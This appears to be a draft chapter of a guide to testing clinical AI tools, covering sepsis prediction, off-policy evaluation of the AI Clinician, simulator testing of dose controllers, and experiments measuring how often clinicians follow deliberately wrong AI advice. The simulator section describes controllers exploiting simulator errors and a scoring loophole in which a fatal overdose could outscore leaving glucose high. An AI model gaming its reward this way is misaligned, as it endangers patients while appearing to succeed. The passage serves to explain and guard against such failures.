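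COMPOSER has also been used in patient care. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients from before and after COMPOSER was introduced. This kind of study shows whether care and survival changed, which an AUROC does not measure. It is much weaker evidence that COMPOSER caused any change, because staffing, other sepsis programmes and the mix of infections can change over the same months.

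A sepsis alarm can also change who counts as septic. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 500 patients with sepsis in the year before it installs the alarm, and 60 of them (12 per cent) die. The next year, the alarm leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 100 mildly ill patients they would otherwise have watched. These patients now meet the definition of sepsis, and two of them die. The death rate falls to 62 ÷ 600, or 10.3 per cent, even if the alarm saved nobody.

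Researchers can guard against this by counting deaths among everyone who arrives with a suspected infection, whether or not doctors later diagnose sepsis. They can also track deaths over the same period at similar hospitals that don't use the model. If deaths fall equally there, the model is probably not the cause. Neither step would show whether withholding uncertain predictions helped, because that requires a comparison with the same model when it gives a prediction for every patient.

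<!-- Editor's note, not for print: COMPOSER's deployment results are missing. The researcher's searches for them were refused, and the only page that names COMPOSER does so in passing. Your brief asks for figures checked at the primary source, so I gave none from memory. That COMPOSER withholds uncertain predictions, and that its study was before-and-after, comes from your brief; the study's title and authors come from the reference list in S4. The explanations of the distance detector and conformal prediction are standard mathematics with invented numbers, as no page covered them. -->

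## Test tools that recommend or deliver treatment

A patient's record shows only the result of the treatment he received, so it cannot directly show how he would have fared if his doctor had followed a tool's advice instead. Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared under a new policy, or rule for choosing treatments, using the records of patients whose doctors followed their own. The benefit claimed for OVISS, the vasopressin model, is such an estimate.

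### Reweighting old records

Many methods of off-policy evaluation use importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimate, which in slightly different notation is:

*V* = (1 ÷ *N*) × sum of (*w* × *R*) over all patients

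*w* = product of *p*new(*a* | *s*) ÷ *p*old(*a* | *s*) over all of a patient's decisions

- *V* is the estimated value of the new policy, meaning the average reward per patient.
- *N* is the number of patients.
- *R* is one patient's total reward, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death.
- *w* is that patient's weight.
- *s* is the patient's state when the doctor made a decision, and *a* is the action the doctor took.
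- *p*new(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the new policy would take action *a* in state *s*, and *p*old(*a* | *s*) is the probability that doctors would.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients in the same state, each needing one decision, doctors gave norepinephrine to 20, and 15 of those 20 survived. The new policy would give it to everyone. Each treated patient has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and each untreated patient has a weight of 0 ÷ 0.8 = 0. The estimated survival rate is (15 × 5) ÷ 100 = 0.75, the same as the survival rate among the 20 treated patients.

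The estimate is right, apart from random error, if the state includes everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the patients' survival. If doctors reserved the drug for patients who looked worst, and the record doesn't describe how patients looked, 75 per cent is too low. No calculation on the records can rule this out, so somebody who knows how doctors make the decision has to judge whether the state includes the important factors.

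### Too few matching records

Doctors treating sepsis make many decisions in a row. If the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, a patient's weight falls to zero as soon as the doctor chooses a different action from the policy's. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records with five decisions each, and doctors chose the policy's action half the time, independently at each decision. The expected number of records that match on all five decisions is 10,000 × 0.5⁵, or about 312. If doctors chose the policy's action one time in ten, it is 10,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.1.

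| How often doctors chose the tool's action | Matching records, 5 decisions | Matching records, 13 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,905 | 2,542 |
| 50% | 312 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | practically none |

With an expected 0.1 matches, there will probably be none, and the estimated survival rate will be zero. If one record matches, its weight is 10⁵ = 100,000. If that patient survived, the estimated survival rate is 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10, or 1,000 per cent. Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*. But with a single match, the estimate is either 0 or 100 per cent, depending on whether that one patient survived.

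Gottesman and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero. Those patients were also unusual, because their records covered an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that copied the doctors' most common choice in every state matched only 167 patients.

A large number of non-zero weights is not enough either, because a few patients can dominate. The effective sample size allows for this:

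effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

If nine patients each have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, their effective sample size is 100² ÷ 8,290, or about 1.2. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of only 93.6 for a learned policy on anti-clotting drugs after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 patients. That is about 0.2 per cent of the total, well below the 10 per cent minimum in a common rule of thumb. The paper attributes the policy's apparent benefit to confounding.

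### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning model for sepsis that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital, in three parts:

- States. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks, with 48 variables in each. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients.
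- Actions. They used five dose levels for intravenous fluid and five for vasopressors, which gives 25 combinations.
- Reward. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100, and one who had died earned −100.

They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, leaving out moves that occurred fewer than five times. An algorithm used these counts to calculate which action in each state led to the highest expected reward. They repeated the process 500 times with different groupings and kept the policy that scored best on a cautious estimate of performance. They then evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive-care units, with death in hospital as the outcome.

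Weighted importance sampling gave an estimated median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average. Patients in the second dataset received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, which would have risen to 30 per cent under the AI Clinician's recommendations. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones.

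The claimed benefit can be roughly converted into death rates. If survival scores 100 and death scores −100, the value is 100 − 200 × the death rate. A value of 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of about 22 per cent, and 84.5 to about 8 per cent. The conversion ignores a small discount that the model applied to later outcomes, but with or without it, the claimed benefit means that different doses of two treatments would have prevented well over half of the deaths. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed. One of the two changes the AI Clinician recommended on average was to give less fluid. A large randomised trial later tested restricting fluid in early septic shock and stopped early after showing no effect on deaths.

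### What was wrong with the evidence

Three of the AI Clinician's developers had already helped Gottesman and others show how such an evaluation can mislead. When the group tested several policies on the Boston data, one form of weighted importance sampling gave the highest value to never treating anyone with fluid or vasopressors. Only patients who received neither treatment matched that policy, and they were healthier to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the same reason for not using off-policy evaluation. Doctors almost always treat critically ill patients, so their deaths get weights near zero.

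Jeter and colleagues (2019) found that a no-drug policy usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that a bias toward withholding treatment could not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do. That is a fair reply, but it does not restore confidence in the estimate, since the same method can rank an obviously dangerous policy above the doctors.

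In the same reply, they pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended action. An action that doctors take 5 per cent of the time may be reasonable, but it is hard to evaluate because, at that rate, the chance of five matches in a row is about 3 in 10 million.

The original study kept every record in the calculation by evaluating a softened policy, which took the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions otherwise. This avoids weights of zero but adds little information. If doctors choose two actions equally often and the tool recommends one, a record with the other action counts about 2,400 times less (0.99 ÷ (0.01 ÷ 24)), so the few closest matches still dominate the estimate.

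The low death rate among patients with matching doses is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between recommended and actual doses for a policy of their own and got a U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the doses matched. They got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so the patients with large gaps are mostly those who were already likely to die.

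### Unusual doses

Jeter and colleagues also showed one patient's blood pressure over time, with the doses their version of the model would have given. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this version was a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients, and that the patient was unusual. His doctors had left his mean pressure at about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with hardly any increase in vasopressor. One patient can't show how often a policy gives bad advice, but a response test that records the recommended dose for many patients could.

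Gottesman and colleagues found a more general fault in their learned policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Because of confounding by treatment, the records link aggressive care with death. They also contain almost no cases in which such patients were left untreated, and the algorithm recommended that option because the records lacked bad results for it.

A policy can also misuse an action because it has no better one. When the researchers let the algorithm decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

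The recommendations also depended on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The resulting policies matched the first on just 26 per cent of treatment choices.

### Three questions about any learned policy

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), also co-authored by Komorowski, proposes three questions for readers of such studies.

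1. Does the algorithm have all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions? For vasopressors, that includes heart disease and what happened over the past 24 hours.
2. How many patients does the estimate really rest on? The answer is the effective sample size, which is larger when the policy stays close to what doctors already do. The method is therefore better suited to refining existing care than to discovering new treatments.
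3. Will the policy behave as intended on future patients? One that earns its reward for reaching a blood pressure target, for example, may harm patients in the long run with too much vasopressor.

These questions also apply to newer systems. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a language-model policy designed to make off-policy evaluation easier. The policy selects a treatment before writing its rationale. This prevents a persuasive explanation from influencing the choice, but it also means that the rationale a doctor reads did not produce the recommendation.

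Tests on current patients remain rare. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of reinforcement learning from past records. Three tested their models in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and 45 relied on past records alone.

The AI Clinician has not moved far beyond that stage either. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for a study in four intensive-care units at two NHS trusts, which aims to confirm that the software runs reliably. The study was still listed as enrolling in its registry entry in April 2026. A second Imperial study, *AI Clinician XP2*, will run the software in real time and was listed as "not yet enrolling" in February 2026. Both studies are observational,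 so neither randomly assigns patients to test whether following the advice saves lives. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device, and these entries give no reason to revise that assessment.

### When four-hour blocks reverse cause and effect

Frost and colleagues found another fault, which arises before training. In 43 of the 50 studies, researchers had converted irregular records into equal blocks of time, as the AI Clinician's developers did.

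Suppose a patient's glucose jumps at 9:10 and a nurse raises the insulin rate at 9:24. If the record is divided into four-hour blocks, a common method pairs the insulin given between 8:00 and 12:00 with the average glucose between 4:00 and 8:00, which was normal. The jump at 9:10 is counted in the next glucose average, for 8:00 to 12:00. In the converted record, the nurse appears to have raised the insulin for no reason, and high glucose followed. An algorithm could learn from this that insulin raises glucose, even though the original record had the events in the right order.

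In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, converting the data into blocks reversed more than 70 per cent of these pairs of high or low readings and insulin changes. Longer blocks reversed more.

To measure the effect on treatment, the researchers trained three algorithms on data from simulated patients and then let each one control the insulin of new simulated patients. After training on four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. Off-policy evaluation on the same blocks did not reveal this, because it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved.

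With the original timing, two of the algorithms did better than the simulated clinician, and the predictions were reasonably accurate. Off-policy evaluation can therefore work under good conditions. But hidden confounding could not arise, because the simulated clinician chose doses using only information in the dataset, whereas real doctors also use what they see at the bedside.

Shorter blocks are only a partial solution. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got their best overall results with blocks of one or two hours. But 72 hours contain 18 four-hour blocks or 72 one-hour blocks, and with each extra decision, the policy's choice may differ from the doctor's. More realistic timing can therefore leave fewer matching records for the evaluation.

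### Testing on simulated patients

With a simulated patient, a tester can give 4 units of insulin, record the result, then return to the same starting point and give 6 units instead. No hospital record contains that comparison. A tester can also try doses that would be unethical to give a person.

The UVA/Padova simulator is the standard test bench for insulin controllers. Its equations describe how carbohydrate moves from the stomach into the blood, how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood, and how the liver releases glucose and the tissues take it up. The full version has 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, each with their own constants for features such as insulin sensitivity, glycogen stores and how fast the stomach empties. Frost and colleagues used a published version with ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children.

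The FDA accepts the simulator only in place of animal studies, so closed-loop algorithms still need human trials. A developer who has passed the simulator tests has shown that the controller works on bodies that behave as the simulator's equations predict.

Those equations also leave out some things that real bodies do. The exercise study by Zou and colleagues found that the simulator lacks some processes that matter when people exercise. A virtual patient catches flu, miscounts a meal or dislodges a pump's tube only if the tester writes that event into the simulation. Frost and colleagues' version randomly varied the interval between insulin decisions, from 10 minutes to two hours, because controllers that expect regular timing may fail when it is irregular.

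### How a controller exploits a simulator's errors

An algorithm that searches for the highest score will find the cases where the simulator overestimates how well a treatment works. Such overestimates can arise by chance alone. Suppose a sepsis simulator uses survival rates from past records, and that in one state 80 per cent of patients survive whichever of the 25 actions they receive. If each action has been tried on only five patients, the chance that all five survived is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. At least one of the 25 actions will almost certainly have no recorded deaths. The algorithm will choose it and report 100 per cent survival, although the true rate is 80 per cent for every action.

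Gottesman and colleagues saw something similar. In their scoring, the doctors' policy had a value of about 30, which corresponds to the real death rate of 21 per cent. A value of 50 would mean that nobody died. The model they had learned from the records gave its best policy a value of about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays in intensive care.

A simulator can make this mistake even if it reproduces usual care perfectly. Komorowski and colleagues ran 2.5 million simulated patients through the AI Clinician's model under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47 per cent, and the real rate was 22.5 per cent. This is a good check on common treatments, but a new policy makes different choices and may depend on parts of the model based on very few patients.

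Errors in a mechanistic simulator can have the same effect. A controller might give large doses after meals and then cut the background insulin when glucose falls. In the simulator, the fall stops 20 minutes after the cut, so a patient at 90 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute levels off at 70. If insulin acts for longer in a real patient and the fall lasts 50 minutes, her glucose reaches 40. The large doses scored well in the simulator only because the simulated insulin wore off too quickly.

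The scoring rule can also contain loopholes. In Frost and colleagues' simulation, an algorithm scores about −17 for every ten minutes that a patient's glucose stays at 300 mg/dL, or roughly −5,000 over the 48-hour test. The test ends early if glucose drops below 10, which would kill a real person. Without a penalty for ending early, an algorithm could score better by giving that patient a fatal overdose than by leaving his glucose at 300. The researchers prevent this with a penalty of 10,000.

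Testing a controller on new virtual patients helps detect whether it has adapted only to the individuals it was trained on. Frost and colleagues used 18 of their virtual patients for training and kept six for the final test. But all of them share the same equations, so a mistake in the equations will also affect the test patients. Developers should also vary the constants beyond their usual range and run the controller on a simulator with different equations. If the controller's advantage disappears on the second simulator, it probably relied on peculiarities of the first.

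### From simulation to a supervised patient

A controller that delivers treatment needs more testing than a tool that only recommends it. The FDA has separate guidance for physiologic closed-loop devices, which include automated insulin pumps and systems that control anaesthesia or blood pressure.

The first thing to test in simulation is delay. Suppose an invented controller aims for a mean blood pressure of 65 mmHg in a patient who would otherwise be at 55. One unit of drug raises the pressure by 10, but only after two minutes. Every minute, the controller changes the dose by the amount that should correct the remaining error:

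change in dose = (65 − measured pressure) ÷ 10

| Minute | Measured pressure | New dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 1 |
| 1 | 55 | 2 |
| 2 | 65 | 2 |
| 3 | 75 | 1 |
| 4 | 75 | 0 |
| 5 | 65 | 0 |
| 6 | 55 | 1 |

One unit would have been enough, but at minute 1 the first dose has not yet acted, so the controller adds another. From minute 6 the cycle repeats, and the pressure swings between 55 and 75 for as long as the controller runs. Dividing by 20 instead of 10 solves the problem in this patient, whose pressure then peaks at 67.5 and settles at 65. In a patient who is twice as sensitive to the drug, the swings would return. Developers therefore have to test the controller on the most and least sensitive patients they expect, as well as the average one.

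In the next stage, engineers connect the real controller and pump to a simulated patient and create faults and disturbances. This exposes problems that software alone may hide, such as a pump that takes a minute to respond or a message that arrives twice. Each test needs a safe response that the engineers have written down beforehand. For the blood pressure controller, the list might begin like this:

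| Event | What the controller measures | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raises the pressure sensor 20 cm | A sudden drop of about 15 mmHg | Hold the dose and ask staff to check the sensor |
| The patient starts to bleed | A steady fall despite rising doses | Stop at the dose limit and call a doctor |
| The cable comes loose | No reading | Keep the last stable dose and sound an alarm |
| The syringe runs out | Falling pressure although the pump reports delivery | Sound an alarm without increasing the dose |

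The first event is dangerous because the wrong reading looks plausible. If the patient's true pressure is 70, the sensor reads 55, and a controller that acts on that reading will give the patient more drug when no more is needed.

The first studies in people should be short, with a clinician present who can take over immediately. An anaesthetist already stays with the patient throughout an operation, which makes supervision easier than for an insulin pump that will eventually run at home overnight. Developers can extend sessions and relax supervision as evidence accumulates. But small studies can't rule out rare failures. If 100 patients complete a study without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

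### Dose limits and fallback modes

A dose limit can protect the patient even when the model behind the controller is wrong. For example, an insulin controller might be allowed to give extra insulin only when glucose is above 140 mg/dL, and no more than 1.5 units in total until the earlier insulin has worn off. If a patient's glucose falls by 40 mg/dL for each unit, the extra insulin can lower it by at most 60, from 140 to 80, however wrong the model is. But if exercise doubles her sensitivity, the same 1.5 units can lower it by 120, to 20. The limit therefore has to be safe for the patient when she is most sensitive to insulin, which makes the controller slower to correct high glucose at other times.

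A fallback mode is what the device does when it can no longer control treatment safely. Switching off isn't always the safest choice. An insulin pump can return to the background rate a doctor set in advance, or pause if the last reliable reading was low. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, so if a blood pressure controller stopped, the patient's pressure could collapse before anybody reached the bed. The controller should hold a recent stable dose and call for help. Staff must also be able to take over, so they need to see the current dose and the reason for the alarm.

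### Why insulin is easier than sepsis

Insulin delivery suits automatic control unusually well. Researchers agree that insulin lowers glucose, a sensor measures the result every few minutes, and developers have a detailed simulator. The effects of a poor dose show up within hours. By contrast, in the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues used, a patient could go through 20 decisions before the only outcome that counted, survival or death. One of the three human trials in Frost and colleagues' review also concerned insulin.

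Blood pressure responds quickly too, so engineers can tell within minutes whether a controller reaches its target. It is much harder to know whether the target is right. Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term but worsened survival. Even if a controller holds every patient at exactly 65 mmHg, its developers still need a trial that counts deaths and organ damage.

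<!-- Editor's note, not for print: two items in the brief are missing because no page covered them. (1) The contents of the FDA's guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices: the section mentions only that the guidance exists. The test stages follow your brief and general engineering practice, with invented numbers, and are not attributed to the FDA. (2) Recent trial results for automated insulin delivery: I gave no figures from memory. Jeter et al. could not be opened, so their points come from Komorowski et al.'s reply. The general description of the UVA/Padova equations is background knowledge and should be checked against the simulator's own paper. -->

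## Measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice

A hospital that counts on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes needs to know how often they do. Patient records from ordinary use rarely show this, because they contain the final decision but not what the doctor would have decided without the tool. Researchers therefore give clinicians old scans or invented cases, make some of the advice wrong on purpose, and measure how often the clinicians follow it.

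### Designing the test

For a tool that advises whether to start antibiotics for suspected sepsis, a test could run like this:

1. Choose past cases, and have a panel agree on the right answer to each without seeing the tool's output.
2. Prepare right and wrong advice for every case, written in the same style.
3. Ask each clinician to judge a case alone, and record the answer.
4. Show the advice and ask for a final answer.
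5. Give the wrong advice on each case to some clinicians and the right advice to others.

The last step keeps case difficulty from distorting the result. If all the wrong advice came with hard cases, even clinicians who ignored the tool would make more mistakes on those cases.

The wrong advice should resemble the tool's real mistakes. If a response test has shown that a sepsis score barely reacts to low blood pressure, the cases should include patients in early shock with a low score. Clinicians will easily reject absurd advice, such as antibiotics for a sprained wrist, so a test that relies on it will underestimate how often they follow wrong advice in practice.

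Asking for an answer first may also change how clinicians behave, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) points out that in practice the advice usually comes before the decision. Testers can imitate this by having each clinician judge half the cases alone and half with the tool, then swapping the halves for other clinicians. This shows the tool's average effect but not which individual answers it changed.

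In a third design, the same people read the same cases twice, far enough apart to forget them. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, left six weeks between readings of the same mammograms. The reading with AI always came second, so practice could account for part of any change. Reversing the order for half the readers would avoid this.

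### Scoring the two failures separately

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant. After rating each lesion, the dermatologists saw an AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers recorded both answers. The dermatologists knew that the AI was about 80 per cent accurate, but not that the researchers had made five of its ratings wrong. The table counts all 5,352 judgements.

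| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |

Wrong advice can mislead only a clinician who was right to begin with, and right advice can rescue only one who was wrong. This gives two rates:

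over-reliance = 82 ÷ (82 + 487) = 14%

under-reliance = 1,245 ÷ (1,245 + 139) = 90%

The advice was usually right, but the dermatologists rarely took it, and their overall accuracy rose only from about 64 to 65 per cent. A tester who saw only that change might conclude that the advice was useless.

The first answers matter just as much when the advice is wrong. The dermatologists gave a wrong final answer in 625 of the 1,115 judgements with wrong advice (56 per cent), but in 543 of those judgements they had been wrong before they saw the advice. Without the first answers, the 56 per cent would look like severe over-reliance.

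The 90 per cent figure probably understates how much the advice mattered. A final answer counted as right only if the slider was clearly on the correct side, so a dermatologist who moved their rating of a malignant lesion from 20 to 50 on the 100-point scale still counted as wrong. But the average weight of advice, a finer measure of reliance, was also low, at about 0.1.

When a case has more than two possible answers, testers can also check whether the clinician made the same mistake as the tool. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents in breast imaging, counts automation bias only when the resident's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. A resident who makes a different mistake has not followed the advice, although it may still have confused her.

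A trust questionnaire cannot replace these counts. Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to accept its corrections, but also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### How often the advice should be wrong

In the experiments described here, between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong, which is more than most hospitals would tolerate from a real tool. The rate is high partly because more wrong advice allows a more precise estimate of over-reliance. Suppose 30 clinicians judge 40 cases each and are right 80 per cent of the time alone. If 5 per cent of the advice is wrong, only about 48 judgements can reveal over-reliance, and a measured rate of 30 per cent is consistent with a true rate of about 17 to 43 per cent. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, about 240 judgements can reveal it, and the range narrows to 24 to 36 per cent. Both ranges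 are somewhat too narrow, because one clinician's answers tend to resemble each other.

Frequent errors in a test may also make clinicians more cautious, especially if they learn the right answer after each case. A hospital could then measure 20 per cent over-reliance in the test but have far more on the ward, where the tool is usually right and people stop checking. Starting the test with a run of correct advice may have the opposite effect, by building trust before the first error. Testers can measure the effect of the error rate by giving two groups of clinicians different rates.

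Whatever rate of wrong advice researchers choose, they should report clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. A hospital can then weight the two figures by how often the tool is right and wrong on its own patients.

### Making the task realistic

Half the mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used showed cancer. Ordinary screening finds cancer in roughly 5 or 6 women per 1,000. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the scans may look harder and be more willing to believe an AI that flags cancer.

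An experiment also lacks the consequences of real care. *Do as AI say*, a study of clinical decision aids, acknowledges that a web-based test can only partly capture the risk in a decision and may change how clinicians behave. Its participants judged only eight cases, so that enough physicians would finish. Testers can get closer to real practice by using the hospital's own software, setting a realistic time limit and mixing the test cases with other work.

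Clinicians on a ward can also follow part of the advice or wait before acting on it. A doctor advised to give a litre of fluid might give half and look again in an hour. An earlier study found that intensive-care clinicians often responded to an AI's treatment advice in these ways. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often miss when AI is useful to clinicians. That is a good reason to record doses, delays and requests for more tests alongside the two failure rates.

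### Radiologists and wrong labels

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

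| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were much more accurate than less experienced ones when the suggestions were wrong, and about as accurate when they were right. Even so, the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

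The trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged not testing the radiologists without AI. The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60 per cent alone, right suggestions raised their score by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

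*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that includes the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers correctly rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3 per cent with it. The rate fell from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 per cent for very experienced readers. With only three readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experience protects readers from following wrong advice. But the study shows why the comparison is needed, since readers flagged more than a third of these scans even without the AI.

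Wrong reassurance from an AI can be as harmful as a false alarm. In an eye-tracking study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at those cases, so some may never have seen the evidence that the AI was wrong.

### Nurses who accepted half the wrong advice

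Most of this research concerns doctors, although nurses often see a tool's advice first. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a pilot study with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant accepted or rejected an AI's recommendations on 21 short invented cases, 11 of which came with wrong advice. After each case, they learned whether the advice had been right.

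Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50 per cent) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5 per cent). The researchers counted a decision as a rejection if the participant did not record it within 45 seconds. Without those decisions, the rejection rate for right recommendations is 13.2 per cent.

Participants could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent. They also rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower for trust on a seven-point scale. But they accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though the feedback showed that the AI was wrong more often than right.

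The 50 per cent is not strictly a rate of over-reliance, because participants did not first judge the cases without the AI. Some would have made the same mistake on their own. Participants had to give diagnoses and treatment, which nurses do not usually decide by themselves, and the researchers say they did not intend to test that skill. A hospital should repeat the measurement with its own nurses on decisions they normally make, such as whether to call a doctor.

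### Is it automation bias or just wrong information?

Training clinicians to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

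Physicians offered the flawed recommendations scored an average of 73.3 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 84.9 per cent for those offered error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger. The 73.3 per cent is also an average across three cases with flawed recommendations and three with sound ones. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the cases with sound recommendations, they scored about 62 per cent on the rest.

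Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the effect of wrong information in general. A physician might do just as badly after reading the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's letter, so a trial in which all the advice comes from an AI cannot separate automation bias from ordinary persuasion.

A control condition that presents the same advice, word for word, as a colleague's opinion would settle the question. Suppose right advice leads to a score of 85 per cent under either label. If wrong advice lowers the score to 65 under both labels, the objection is correct. If it lowers the score to 65 under the AI label but only to 75 under the colleague's, half of the 20-point fall under the AI label comes from the belief that a machine gave the advice.

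The trial also needed a group with no advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 73 per cent, the flawed recommendations failed to help but did no harm, whereas if they would have scored 80, the recommendations did real damage. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review, treats evidence from simulated experiments and from trials without the necessary comparison only as a signal for further research.

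Patients suffer the same harm whether doctors believed the wrong advice because a machine produced it or because it was well written, so the objection matters less than it may seem when a hospital is choosing a tool. A faulty tool can also mislead more doctors than a mistaken colleague, because it can repeat its mistake to everyone who uses it. The reason doctors believed the advice matters more when choosing a remedy, because warnings about AI will do little if doctors would believe the same text from anyone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has since tested one kind of countermeasure.

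### Physicians who did not learn from results

Vinas and colleagues tested whether clinicians who follow wrong advice at first stop once they see how patients fare. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, deciding each time whether to give a new drug and then learning whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was false, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

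| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
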